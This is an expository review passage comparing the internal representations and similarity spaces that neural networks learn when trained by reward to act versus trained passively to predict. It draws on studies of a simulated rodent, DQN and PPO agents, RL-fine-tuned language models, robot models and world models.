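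Two numbers describe every image correctly, but the same movement does not always change them in the same way. If there are ten horizontal positions, a step to the right usually adds 1, but from position 10 it leads back to position 1. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that no representation with two numbers can make each action a single linear operation. A representation with four numbers can, because each coordinate can be placed on a circle, where every step is a rotation by the same angle. The researchers trained another network on triples of an image, an action and the next image, and designed it to learn this kind of representation.

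The two representations have different similarity spaces. On a line, positions 1 and 10 are as far apart as possible, while on a circle they are neighbors. An animal in this world would have good reason to treat them as close, because they are one step apart.

But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting, because the second network had a different objective as well as different data. It had to predict the next image with one fixed matrix for each action. A passive learner could also discover the circle from ordinary video, in which the disc would repeatedly vanish on one side and appear on the other. The theorem also applies only to changes that can be undone, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that eating an object may not be one of them.

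### Learning from records of other agents' actions

As with the color-changing worlds, a passive learner can avoid many of these limits by studying someone else's actions. If a person shakes the bush at random times, the learner can find out from the records how often the bird calls afterwards.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that systems trained passively, and able to interact with the world only when tested, can learn strategies for finding and using causal relationships. Explanations in language helped. The finding is relevant to language models because the writing they learn from includes many descriptions of what people tried, what happened and why.

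Such records can also mislead. Suppose a hunter shakes bushes only after spotting a bird that is about to call. The records would show a call after nearly every shake, even if shaking has no effect. A learner that shakes bushes itself, at times that do not depend on the bird, avoids this error. A learner that only studies the hunter needs to know why the hunter chose those moments, or needs records from people who chose different ones.

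Records also lack information about actions nobody tried. The yoked Atari players in Ostrovski and colleagues' experiment had a record of every action and reward but still overrated moves that the active player had rarely made. A larger and more varied collection of records would reduce this problem without giving the learner a body. However, an agent that acts can choose the experiment that would settle its own uncertainty, while a passive learner depends on someone having already done it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* cites evidence from people, animals and RL agents that active learning can be substantially more efficient, and predicts that passively trained systems will generally develop more robust causal strategies if they are also trained actively afterward.

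## Networks trained to act and networks trained to predict on the same images

The theory of agents with many goals can show which distinctions an agent needs, but researchers have to train networks and compare their similarity spaces to find out how a network will arrange those distinctions. Lindsay and colleagues made an early direct comparison between their simulated rodent's visual network and seven kinds of network that learned from the same family of images without acting.

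### The rodent's network and seven that never acted

Three of the seven kinds of network learned without labels, and the other four learned to predict facts about the rodent's situation, such as which task it was doing. Lindsay and colleagues trained three copies of each kind from different random starting weights, and also examined untrained networks.

| What the network learned to do | Dimensions in its last layer |
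|---|---|
| Earn reward in the four tasks (the rodent) | 22 |
| Rebuild the image | 10.67 |
| Rebuild the image from a summary with added noise | 8 |
| Judge whether two images are consecutive | 5.33 |
| Identify the task | 4.33 |
| Predict the body's orientation | 3.67 |
| Predict the reward that followed the image | 1.33 |
| Predict task, orientation and reward together | 7 |

The number of dimensions is the number of independent directions needed to account for 85 percent of the variation in the layer's activity. If all 128 units in the last layer rose and fell together, one direction would be enough.

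A representational similarity analysis (RSA) compared the networks at four layers. Many of the correlations between networks were close to 1 in the first layer and close to 0 in the last. The rodent's network was on average the least like the others, especially in the first three layers. Its best matches included the network that identified the task, probably because the rodent has to use what it sees to work out which task it faces.

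The most secure finding is that the training objective can rearrange a network's similarity space even when the input statistics stay the same and the network does not act. The networks that never acted shared an architecture, a source of images and a training procedure, and copies with the same objective stayed much alike, so the objective is the most likely reason that the different kinds diverged.

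*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) reports a milder version of this pattern in a contrastive network and a network trained with labels. Layers in these networks add changes to a running total. Beyond the first few layers, the two networks added quite different changes, but their running totals remained similar. The apparent effect of the training objective therefore depends partly on whether researchers compare the changes or the totals.

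### Sparse activity and nearly equal distances

Individual units in the rodent's network responded to fewer images. Lindsay and colleagues measured each unit's selectivity, or sparsity, as

s = (1 − (Σr)²/(nΣr²)) / (1 − 1/n)

where r is the unit's response to an image and n is the number of images. With four images, a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0, one that responds equally to two scores 0.67, and one that responds to only one scores 1. Units in the rodent's network were more selective than those in the other networks, particularly in the last two layers. Most pairs of images produced unrelated patterns of activity in the rodent's network, even when the task network encoded them similarly.

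This makes the RSA result harder to interpret. Suppose the distances from one gap to another gap, to a patch of floor and to the sky are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the task network, but 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02 in the rodent network. The order is the same in both, so the rank correlation is 1. But shifting the rodent network's distances by a few hundredths could reverse their order and bring the correlation to −1. Part of the rodent network's low similarity to the others could therefore come from nearly equal distances rather than large differences in what the networks group together.

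The number of dimensions measures how spread out a network's variation is, not how many distinctions the network makes. If overall brightness accounted for 90 percent of a network's variation, the network would count as one-dimensional, even if the other 10 percent were enough to tell every image apart. The 22 dimensions therefore don't rule out that an agent can ignore whatever doesn't affect its reward.

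An agent with spare capacity also doesn't need to discard useless distinctions. The untrained networks had many dimensions in their last layer too, so the other kinds of training seem to have reduced the number, and training by reward may simply have reduced it less.

### What else could set the rodent's network apart

Lindsay and colleagues had only one reward-trained network, which came from an earlier project by Josh Merel and colleagues, so we don't know how closely a second network trained from different starting weights would have resembled it. The training procedures also differed. For example, the other networks were penalized for large weights, which may have reduced their dimensions.

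The rodent's visual network was also part of a larger system. Networks with memory received its output along with information about the body, estimated future reward, and produced 38 movement commands. To find out what vision contributed, Lindsay and colleagues trained new networks to predict these commands. Images alone predicted them very poorly. Information about the body explained about 40 percent of the variation in the commands, and a network that received both learned not to use the images.

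Yet the rodent needs vision to identify its task and perform well. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that it uses vision, with the help of memory, to recognize goals and plan over longer periods. If so, some of the groupings that guide its behavior may form only after the visual network has processed the images. That network might represent almost all images distinctly, with later parts of the system grouping those that require a jump. Comparing only the visual networks would miss those groups.

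The network that predicted the rodent's rewards had only 1.33 dimensions, so learning about reward is not enough to produce a high-dimensional code. But this network had to produce only one number for each image, while the rodent had to control a body over many steps. The rodent's extra dimensions could come from the number of outputs, the memory, the information about its body, or acting itself.

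The untrained networks were fairly similar to the trained ones through most of the layers, so the agreement in early layers may come more from architecture than from learning. Usama and Chang found something similar in language models. The rodent always had the same four tasks, so the study can't show whether more tasks would have brought its network closer to the others.

### A closer comparison in the maze

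*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (Nayebi, Kong and colleagues, 2023) removed some of these differences. It used only the rodent's maze task and trained its agents on episodes recorded in advance, so no agent could select its own training images. In one agent, every part learned from reward, including the visual network. In another, the visual network learned from maze images by contrastive training and was then frozen while the rest of the agent learned from reward. Two more agents had frozen visual networks trained on photographs.

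| Images the visual network learned from | Its objective | Average reward in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Predict labels | 262 |
| Photographs | Contrastive | 297 |
| Maze | Contrastive | 412 |
| Maze | Reward | 462 |

When the visual networks learned from maze images, the agent trained by reward throughout earned 50 more than the agent with a contrastive visual network. An agent with a contrastive visual network earned 115 more if that network had learned from maze images instead of photographs. Changing the images had a larger effect here than changing the objective, although a less drastic change of images would presumably have had a smaller one.

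The contrastive maze network was better at tasks it had not been trained for. On new images, Nayebi and colleagues found that it provided better information than the reward-trained network about textures and about the category, position, size and pose of objects. The reward-trained network seems to have lost, or never learned, some distinctions that the maze did not require, as we would expect of a learner with one goal and limited capacity.

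These tests measured only how useful each network's activity was, not how each network arranged the same images. The contrastive network learned by matching altered copies of images, so it was also not strictly a predictor.

### Comparisons with animal brains

If reward shapes visual categories in animals, reward-trained networks might resemble the visual cortex more closely than other networks. Lindsay and colleagues tested this with recordings from mice that had viewed natural scenes. The simulated rodent's network, the network that judged consecutive images and the network that predicted reward matched the recordings best. One layer of the simulated rodent's network had the highest average match in every visual area, but individual copies of the consecutive-image network sometimes matched better.

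Nayebi and colleagues found the opposite in their maze comparison, where the contrastive network predicted mouse neurons better than the reward-trained one. They point out that Lindsay and colleagues had used weaker methods of learning without labels. The two studies also compared networks with neurons differently, since Nayebi and colleagues fitted weights to the neurons in their main analysis instead of using RSA.

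The differences between objectives are also fairly small. In one architecture that Nayebi and colleagues trained on photographs, the network scored 33.6 percent at predicting mouse neurons before any training, so much of the match did not depend on learning. The score was 35.0 percent after training to reconstruct images, 36.1 percent after training on labels, and 40.1 percent after training with one of the contrastive objectives.

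The mice in these recordings only watched images. In *Mouse vs. AI*, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) set up a competition in which mice and RL agents look for the same target in the same virtual landscape. Entrants can train their agents only on the task. The organizers then measure how well each agent's visual activity predicts the activity of neurons in the foraging mice.

In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham and Dao (2026) describe their winning entries. A network with two convolutional layers did best when fog and other disturbances changed the scene, while a network with 16 such layers predicted the neurons best. Both learned the same task, so one network can match the brain better than another without having a different training objective. The deeper network's advantage in predicting neurons contrasts with Nayebi and colleagues' finding that shallow networks match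 the mouse brain as well as deep ones do.

Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*, used rewards to train six networks on different tasks in the shooting game Doom, and trained two similar networks to classify images. Two of the game-playing networks predicted the responses of neurons in the first two visual areas of macaques about as well as the better classifier did. In two later areas, including the inferior temporal cortex, both classifiers predicted responses better than all six game-playing networks.

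The choice of training images could explain much of the difference. The better classifier had learned from objects and textures chosen to resemble the test images, while the game players had seen only Doom's simple graphics. The other classifier, which learned from a simpler set of images, predicted the first two areas worse than an untrained network did. Another possible explanation is that a game player has little need to identify objects. The study did not include a predictive network.

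### Two ways of learning from reward

The similarity space a network learns from reward can also depend on the learning method. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two common methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly learns which actions to favor and estimates future reward mainly to make that learning more stable.

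In a square of four rooms with food in the top-right room, an agent in the top-left room has to go right to reach the food, and an agent in the bottom-right room has to go up. The two rooms are mirror images, each one step from the food, so grouping them helps a network estimate future reward. A network that learns which action to take benefits instead from separating them and grouping the bottom-right room with other places where the best move is up.

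Halvagal and colleagues found this difference in a maze with six successive choices between two paths. The two networks had identical layers up to their outputs, and both solved the maze. The DQN network gave similar representations to positions that were equivalent by symmetry, while the PPO network gave similar representations to positions with the same best action. These groupings overlap very little, since only 5 percent of the pairs of positions that share a best action are also equivalent by symmetry.

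The two methods also collect data differently, so the researchers tested a third method, which estimates future reward as DQN does but learns from its current behavior as PPO does. In a smaller maze, this third method grouped positions by symmetry, which suggests that the objective caused the difference. The same general pattern appeared in the games Pong and Cartpole, although the grouping by symmetry was weaker, particularly in Pong.

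Whether training on reward produces the same categories as training on prediction may therefore depend on the kind of RL, and results from Lindsay and colleagues' single rodent can't be generalized to every kind. Halvagal and colleagues did not train a predictive network, but one that predicted the next view of the maze would probably group neighboring positions together, which would be a third arrangement.

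### Distinctions that reward leaves out

The rodent's visual network kept most images apart, but training with reward can also remove distinctions between images. *A Computational Model of Representation Learning in the Brain Cortex* (2021) describes a model that sorts images by color, shape or size. It combines learning without labels and reinforcement learning (RL), and the contribution of each is varied. As the contribution of RL increased, the model rebuilt the images less accurately from its internal representations, with a correlation of 0.68 between the level of RL and the error.

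The information that remained depended on the sorting rule. When the model sorted by color, the rebuilt images were colored blobs without a definite shape. When it sorted by shape, they were typical shapes without their original color or size. This supports the view that training with reward makes a network keep the information its task requires and lose other information. The rodent may have kept more because it had four tasks and a complicated body to control, or because its network had more capacity.

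Training on reward can preserve a distinction only if the input makes it available. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens simulated foragers that had to eat to survive (*A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, 2024). At each step, a forager's reward was its current satiety, from 0 to 100. The ten kinds of food changed satiety by amounts from −25 to +50.

In one version, all the nourishing foods looked like red apples and all the harmful ones like blue apples. Agents learned to eat red apples and avoid blue ones, but they could not tell a red apple worth 10 from one worth 50. In another version, most kinds of food had their own striped pattern, and agents tended to seek the most nourishing foods and avoid the most harmful. The foods had the same values in both versions, so the finer categories must have come from the richer input.

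Some agents also received a signal of their own satiety. They often stopped in front of food when they were nearly full, apparently waiting until they could benefit from all of it. The signal entered after the visual network, so a given image produced the same visual activity whether the agent was hungry or full. An agent can therefore respond differently to the same object depending on its needs without changing how it encodes the image, as von Uexküll's hermit crab may do with the anemone. Sokoloski and colleagues did not compare their foragers with a predictive network.

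### Adding prediction to reward

Many RL agents learn to predict as well as to earn reward. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) tested what prediction adds in a grid of 64 places, one of which contained a hidden reward. In the main comparison, every version of the agent learned from random movements, so reward could not affect which places an agent visited during training. Differences between the versions therefore had to come from the objective.

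The added objective had two parts. One reduced the squared difference between the representation the agent predicted for the next moment and the actual one. The other pushed apart the representations of randomly chosen observations. Without the second part, the agent could predict perfectly by giving every place the same representation.

The agent that learned only from reward tended to spread apart its representations of places near the reward. The agent that also predicted captured the layout of the whole grid better. A third agent, with only the part of the objective that pushes representations apart, spaced the places evenly without reflecting the layout. All three could find the reward if their networks were large enough, but the predicting agent needed fewer units.

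Fang and Stachenfeld then froze the visual network and moved the reward. Agents that had learned to predict further ahead adapted faster, because their similarity spaces already reflected how the places were connected. But when the researchers kept the reward in place and scrambled the connections between places, the predicting agents learned more slowly than agents trained only to keep representations apart.

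Learning to predict and learning from reward also each produced changes like those seen in animals. Nuo Li and James DiCarlo had found that neurons in the monkey temporal cortex change their preferences when experimenters repeatedly show two different objects in sequence. Units in the visual network changed similarly, but only if the agent learned to predict. Learning from reward slightly increased the share of units that preferred a rewarded pattern of stripes, as an earlier experiment had found in mice. A brain could therefore show both kinds of change even if its categories don't depend on exposure alone or reward alone.

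Training on reward may need to be supplemented with training on prediction. Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents to hide objects in simulated homes while other agents looked for them. Reward alone did not produce good visual representations, because the training signal was too noisy after passing back through many layers. The researchers therefore also trained the visual network to predict the next image from the current image and the action, and to infer the action from the two images. This weakness of reward as a training signal might also help explain why the simulated rodent's network kept so many dimensions.

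The resulting network did well on tasks unrelated to the game. On a test of recognizing scenes in real photographs, it scored 19.6, compared with 9.2 for a network trained to rebuild images of the simulated homes and 6.3 for an agent trained to navigate them. A network trained on more than a million labeled photographs scored 41.1.

Weihs and colleagues see this as evidence for learning through play, but it doesn't show that reward alone produced the benefit, much of which may have come from predicting the effects of actions. The agents that hid objects also opened things and moved objects, so they saw different images from the other networks, and play may have helped mainly by giving them more useful input.

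### More tasks and different architectures

Recent work on the number of tasks a network is trained on has not yet compared an agent with a predictor on the same images. In the most controlled test, *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) trained text-predicting networks on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks received only the cities' code numbers and the answers, not the cities' coordinates.

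Networks that each learned a different task arranged the cities differently. Networks that learned two or three tasks were more alike, even when they had no task in common. Their average CKA similarity leveled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. When one network learned all seven tasks, a map of the world appeared in the main directions of its activity.

This supports Huh and colleagues' argument that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. But every network was trained to predict the next character, and the tasks changed only the text it learned from, so this is convergence among predictors with different input. All seven tasks also depend on the same coordinates. A rodent's tasks may have less in common, since judging the width of a gap and timing two taps require different information.

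Even networks with the same predictive objective may not converge if their architectures differ. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) trained systems built on several existing visual networks to predict how a scene would change. Those built on transformers became more alike, but one built on a residual network, the type of architecture the simulated rodent used, remained different from them.

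## What changes when a pretrained predictor is trained to act

The simulated rodent started from random weights, but many current agents first learn to predict text, images or video and then learn to act. Researchers can therefore compare the same network before and after it learns to act.

### From predictor to agent

A language model starts by learning to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its error is −log p. The model did not write the text, so at this stage it is a passive predictive model.

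After pretraining, most of the models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) went through supervised fine-tuning and then RL. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same measure of error as pretraining but applies it to examples of good answers, so the model learns by imitation. In RL, the model produces its own answers and receives rewards for them. One common method has the model attempt each task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so training favors the two successes and discourages the six failures. When the model can run a program or click on a web page, the result becomes part of its next input, which makes the model an agent.

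A robot model usually starts from a network that has learned to answer questions about images. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a vision encoder turns patches of the camera image into lists of numbers, and a language model processes them together with the words of an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the star". The model then outputs tokens that stand for movements instead of words. It learns from recorded demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's next movement, using the same error measure as text prediction.

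A robot model trained this way is still a predictor while it learns, because it neither chooses the movements nor receives a reward. If its categories change, the change comes from what it has to predict and the images it sees, not from acting. Some researchers train robot models with reinforcement learning instead, which has different effects.

### Language models before and after RL

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) compared language models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task through RL or supervised fine-tuning. They gave each model random Wikipedia paragraphs and measured how closely its similarity space matched the original model's, using a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are near neighbors in both models. The match was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

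Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Suppose a model answers a question with A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and both A and B are correct. RL trains on the model's own answers. If it only removes the wrong ones, the model will answer A 62.5 percent of the time and B 37.5 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always answer B will instead push B toward 100 percent. Both models are then always right, but the second has changed much more. Its KL divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of this change, is about 1.20, compared with 0.22 for the first. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a basic form of RL reaches the solution closest to the starting model by this measure among those that always succeed.

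Something other than reward itself may keep the model close to its starting point. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, a model that learned only from its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, kept its earlier abilities about as well as one trained with full RL. So did a model trained to imitate an RL-trained model's answers. This second model is similar to a yoked control, and its success suggests that the choice of training data matters more than whether the learner produced the data itself. However, these comparisons measured abilities, not similarity spaces. The score of 0.94 also came from Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks, so it doesn't show whether RL regrouped the problems the model had practiced.

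RL also seems to change fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does. Mukherjee and colleagues found that between 68.5 and 96 percent of a model's weights stayed the same during RL, compared with 6 to 15 percent during supervised fine-tuning. But Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights in their own models to rounding. Language models often store weights in a format with only two or three significant digits, so a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, and smaller updates are lost. With a more precise format, RL produced equally good models but no longer left most weights unchanged. The changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found also reached nearly every layer, so they could have rearranged a similarity space even if most weights did stay the same.

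A more direct approach is to compare the features that the models use. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained one copy of a model with RL and another with supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematical problems. They then used a crosscoder, a network that describes the activity of several models as sums of shared features. Each feature has a strength in each model, and the researchers calculated

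(strength in the trained model) / (strength in the original model + strength in the trained model)

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5, one found only in the trained model scores 1, and one found only in the original scores 0. Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. After supervised fine-tuning, many features also scored above 0.8 and a noticeable number scored near 0, so the training had added some features and dropped others. After RL, few features scored near either extreme.

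The researchers then looked at questions on other subjects that the original model got wrong and the RL model got right. In one model, 16 features were consistently more active after RL across five sets of such questions. When the researchers strengthened these features in the original model, it correctly answered 56 percent of the science questions that only the RL model had got right. RL therefore seems to have made more use of features that already existed. But these features might control how the model works toward an answer and have little to do with which things it treats as alike.

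*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) attributes the tool use a model learned through RL to a single feature. But replacing the activity of a model trained to use tools with the crosscoders' reconstructions raised its rate of correct tool use from 19 to about 50 percent on average. Because the reconstructions changed behavior this much, they may not contain quite the same features as the model.

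### Agents that learn to see and act

Games and simulated rooms come closer to the rodent's situation, because an agent's actions change the images it receives. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model already trained on images and text. Its success rate rose from about 16 to 78 percent in a game where it had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and from 13 to 80 percent in a game where it had to push a box onto a target.

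The researchers paused training at regular intervals and tested what they could read from different parts of the network. For each part, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to use that part's activity to count the holes or boxes in an image.

| Part of the network | Accuracy at counting holes | Accuracy at counting boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 66–69%, with no trend | 21–24%, with no trend |
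| Middle layer of the language model | Rose from 81% to 92% | Rose from 48% to 64% |
| Last layer of the language model | Rose from 81% to 86% | Rose from 46% to 61% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL mainly taught the language model to use what the vision encoder already provided. As evidence, they increased the original model's attention to the image without further training, and its accuracy at counting holes rose from 28.9 to 33.9 percent. This reproduced only part of the benefit of RL.

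Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the vision encoder's similarity space may have changed even though its probe scores stayed flat. Even before RL, the probes did better with the language model's layers than with the encoder. The language model gets all its information about the image from the encoder, so the encoder must have contained information that the probes could not easily extract. RL could have rearranged that information without changing the scores.

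Another copy of the model learned by imitating 2,400 expert games, and its answers to questions about the images did not improve. Zhang and colleagues say that this copy saw the same visual states as the RL agent. But the states came from an expert's games instead of its own attempts, so it probably saw some of them more or less often than the RL agent did. The comparison therefore does not fully separate the effect of reward from that of input statistics.

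Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, compared vision encoders from models trained on preferences with those from models trained by imitation. They detached each encoder after training and tested how well a simple classifier could use its activity to sort photographs into categories. The classifier was about 2 percentage points more accurate with encoders from the preference-trained models. Despite the paper's title, these models did not act. They learned from a fixed set of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, and never generated their own data. The models trained by imitation saw only the preferred answers, so the rejected ones may have provided extra information. The result is therefore stronger evidence for an effect of the objective and training examples on visual categories than for an effect of acting.

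### Robot models that lose distinctions

Imitation had a much more visible effect on OpenVLA, a robot model built from an image-and-text model called Prismatic. Kachaev and colleagues asked both models about photographs of cups, bottles and knives and plotted the models' activity for each object's name. The three kinds of object formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they can make groups look more or less separate than they are.

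The researchers also tested whether the models could find a board with a particular color or symbol. Both models identified the right color 69 percent of the time, but success with public information signs fell from 62 percent in Prismatic to 24 percent in OpenVLA, and success with traffic signs fell from 48 to 29 percent. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA kept its knowledge of color because color helps control a robot and appears in robot data, while signs rarely do. The results fit equally well with the idea that action preserves useful distinctions and with an explanation based on input statistics.

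Prismatic had to answer in words, while OpenVLA had to place a carrot on the right board. OpenVLA might still distinguish some signs internally without being able to use that distinction to guide its arm, much like the passive kittens at the visual cliff. In a separate test on ordinary photographs, further imitation training reduced a simple classifier's accuracy slightly, from 79.9 to 77.5 percent. But the higher figure came from OpenVLA after its original robot training, so the test did not measure any loss from that training.

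Kachaev and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a term to the training objective. The term kept OpenVLA's visual representations close to those of another vision network, which had not learned to control a robot. This raised the classifier's accuracy to 82.1 percent and made the robot better at most new tasks. For example, its success with unfamiliar objects rose from 49 to 61 percent. General visual categories therefore seem to help a robot act. But when the researchers froze the vision encoder, the robot almost always failed, so the encoder also had to change somewhat for the robot to learn its task.

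RL may preserve more of a robot model's abilities than imitation does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained OpenVLA to pick up a can, using either RL or demonstrations from another robot model, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. At the same level of success with the can, the model trained with RL kept more of its ability with drawers. They did not report how either method changed the model's visual categories, so the overlap between cups and knives could come from imitation, and RL might avoid it.

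### World models that grow alike

Other agents plan with a world model. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, the August 2026 study in which only systems that used transformers became more alike, tested whether learning to predict the effects of actions makes representations converge. Its world models all received recorded actions as input, and none received a reward. Each consisted of a fixed vision network and a new predictor network that learned to predict the vision network's representation of the next image.

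Of the vision networks, DINOv2 had learned from images without labels, SigLIP from matching images with text, and MAE from filling in missing parts of images. The comparison also included a smaller residual network, the only one that was not a transformer. The researchers trained each world model in five simulated settings, including a maze and a task with a rope, and measured how many nearest neighbors its predictor shared with that of the world model built on a small version of DINOv2.

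The predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became more like the DINOv2 predictor in most settings. Those built on larger versions of DINOv2 were similar to that predictor from the start and changed less.

Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks that supplied their input. They became more alike as they learned, but they generally did not become more like their own vision networks. The increase therefore did not simply come from similarities between the vision networks. However, similarity did not keep rising steadily when training continued for up to five times as long.

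The residual network's predictor may have stayed apart from the others because of the network's architecture, or because a model that has learned little about a task is less likely to converge with a better one. When choosing actions in a pushing task, the world model with the residual network succeeded in only 26 percent of attempts, compared with 90 percent for the small DINOv2 model. In the maze, though, it did about as well as some of the larger DINOv2 models, so poor performance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

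Predictors with similar neighbors were not always interchangeable. The researchers joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained a small network to translate between them. In a task that involved getting past a wall, the combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded 62 percent of the time, while the combination with MAE layers first and SigLIP layers last never succeeded.

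All these models correspond to the "predictor given the actions" in the earlier comparison of learners. They provide some evidence that a shared predictive objective can make different learners converge, even when the data include actions. The evidence doesn't show whether an agent trained by reward would converge with them.

### Why the starting point matters

The similarity score of 0.94 after RL may only mean that RL didn't change the agent very much. The agent started as a copy of the predictor, so their similarity was 1 before RL began. The high score therefore doesn't by itself show that acting and predicting lead to the same categories.

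Shenfeld and colleagues' theory makes this problem worse. If RL tends to find the successful solution closest to its starting point, an agent will resemble the predictor it came from even when many other solutions would earn just as much reward. In one of their experiments, a network saw handwritten digits and earned a reward for answering with any digit of the same parity. A network that starts out answering "4" to most even digits can keep doing so and earn the maximum reward, as can one that starts out answering "8". Each network would still resemble its earlier self after RL, but that resemblance would not show that reward favors either answer.

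A more informative experiment would give the same RL training to two predictors with different similarity spaces. If the resulting agents became more like each other, the shared task would be a likely reason. Researchers could also train an agent from random weights and compare it with a predictor that learned from the same images, as in the rodent study. Such an agent could not have inherited the predictor's categories.

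A large change after RL would be easier to interpret than a small one, because starting from a pretrained model makes a large change less likely. Researchers would still need to rule out a change in the data as the cause. For example, a language model pretrained on text about almost everything and then trained with RL only on mathematics gets new input as well as a new objective.

### The era of experience

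The modest changes measured so far might also reflect how much today's agents still depend on human data. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems will increasingly learn from the results of their own actions, until this experience far exceeds the human data used to train them. AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems, learned from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more through RL.

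Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn over long periods instead of in short conversations. The agents' rewards would come from measurable results, such as a student's exam scores or the strength of a new material, not just from people's opinions of their answers. They also expect agents to develop ways of reasoning that differ from human language. They point out that an agent that only imitated the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have had to test its beliefs against the world to replace that explanation.

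There is a good argument that agents' categories will diverge from those of a model that predicts human text. If people group two materials together because no one has noticed the difference, predicting what people write rarely requires a model to separate them. An agent that tests the materials could discover that one breaks under a load the other can carry. With enough such discoveries, the similarity space inherited from human writing could become a small part of what the agent has learned.

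The best reply is that this argument counts against learning only from human data, not against learning by prediction. A passive model that received the agent's test results could learn to separate the same two materials. Silver and Sutton themselves propose that agents build a world model to predict the consequences of their actions, and correct it when its predictions fail. The change from spirits to modern physics also produced much better predictions. Agents that experiment widely might therefore move away from human categories but still converge with one another and with predictors trained on their records.

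Sutton's more recent comments in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* suggest an answer to this reply. He argues that the world will always be larger than any agent's model of it. If so, no learner can keep every distinction available in its experience, and an agent and a predictor with the same experience could keep different ones, as in the example of the four foods. How much they differ would depend on how varied the agent's goals are relative to its capacity.
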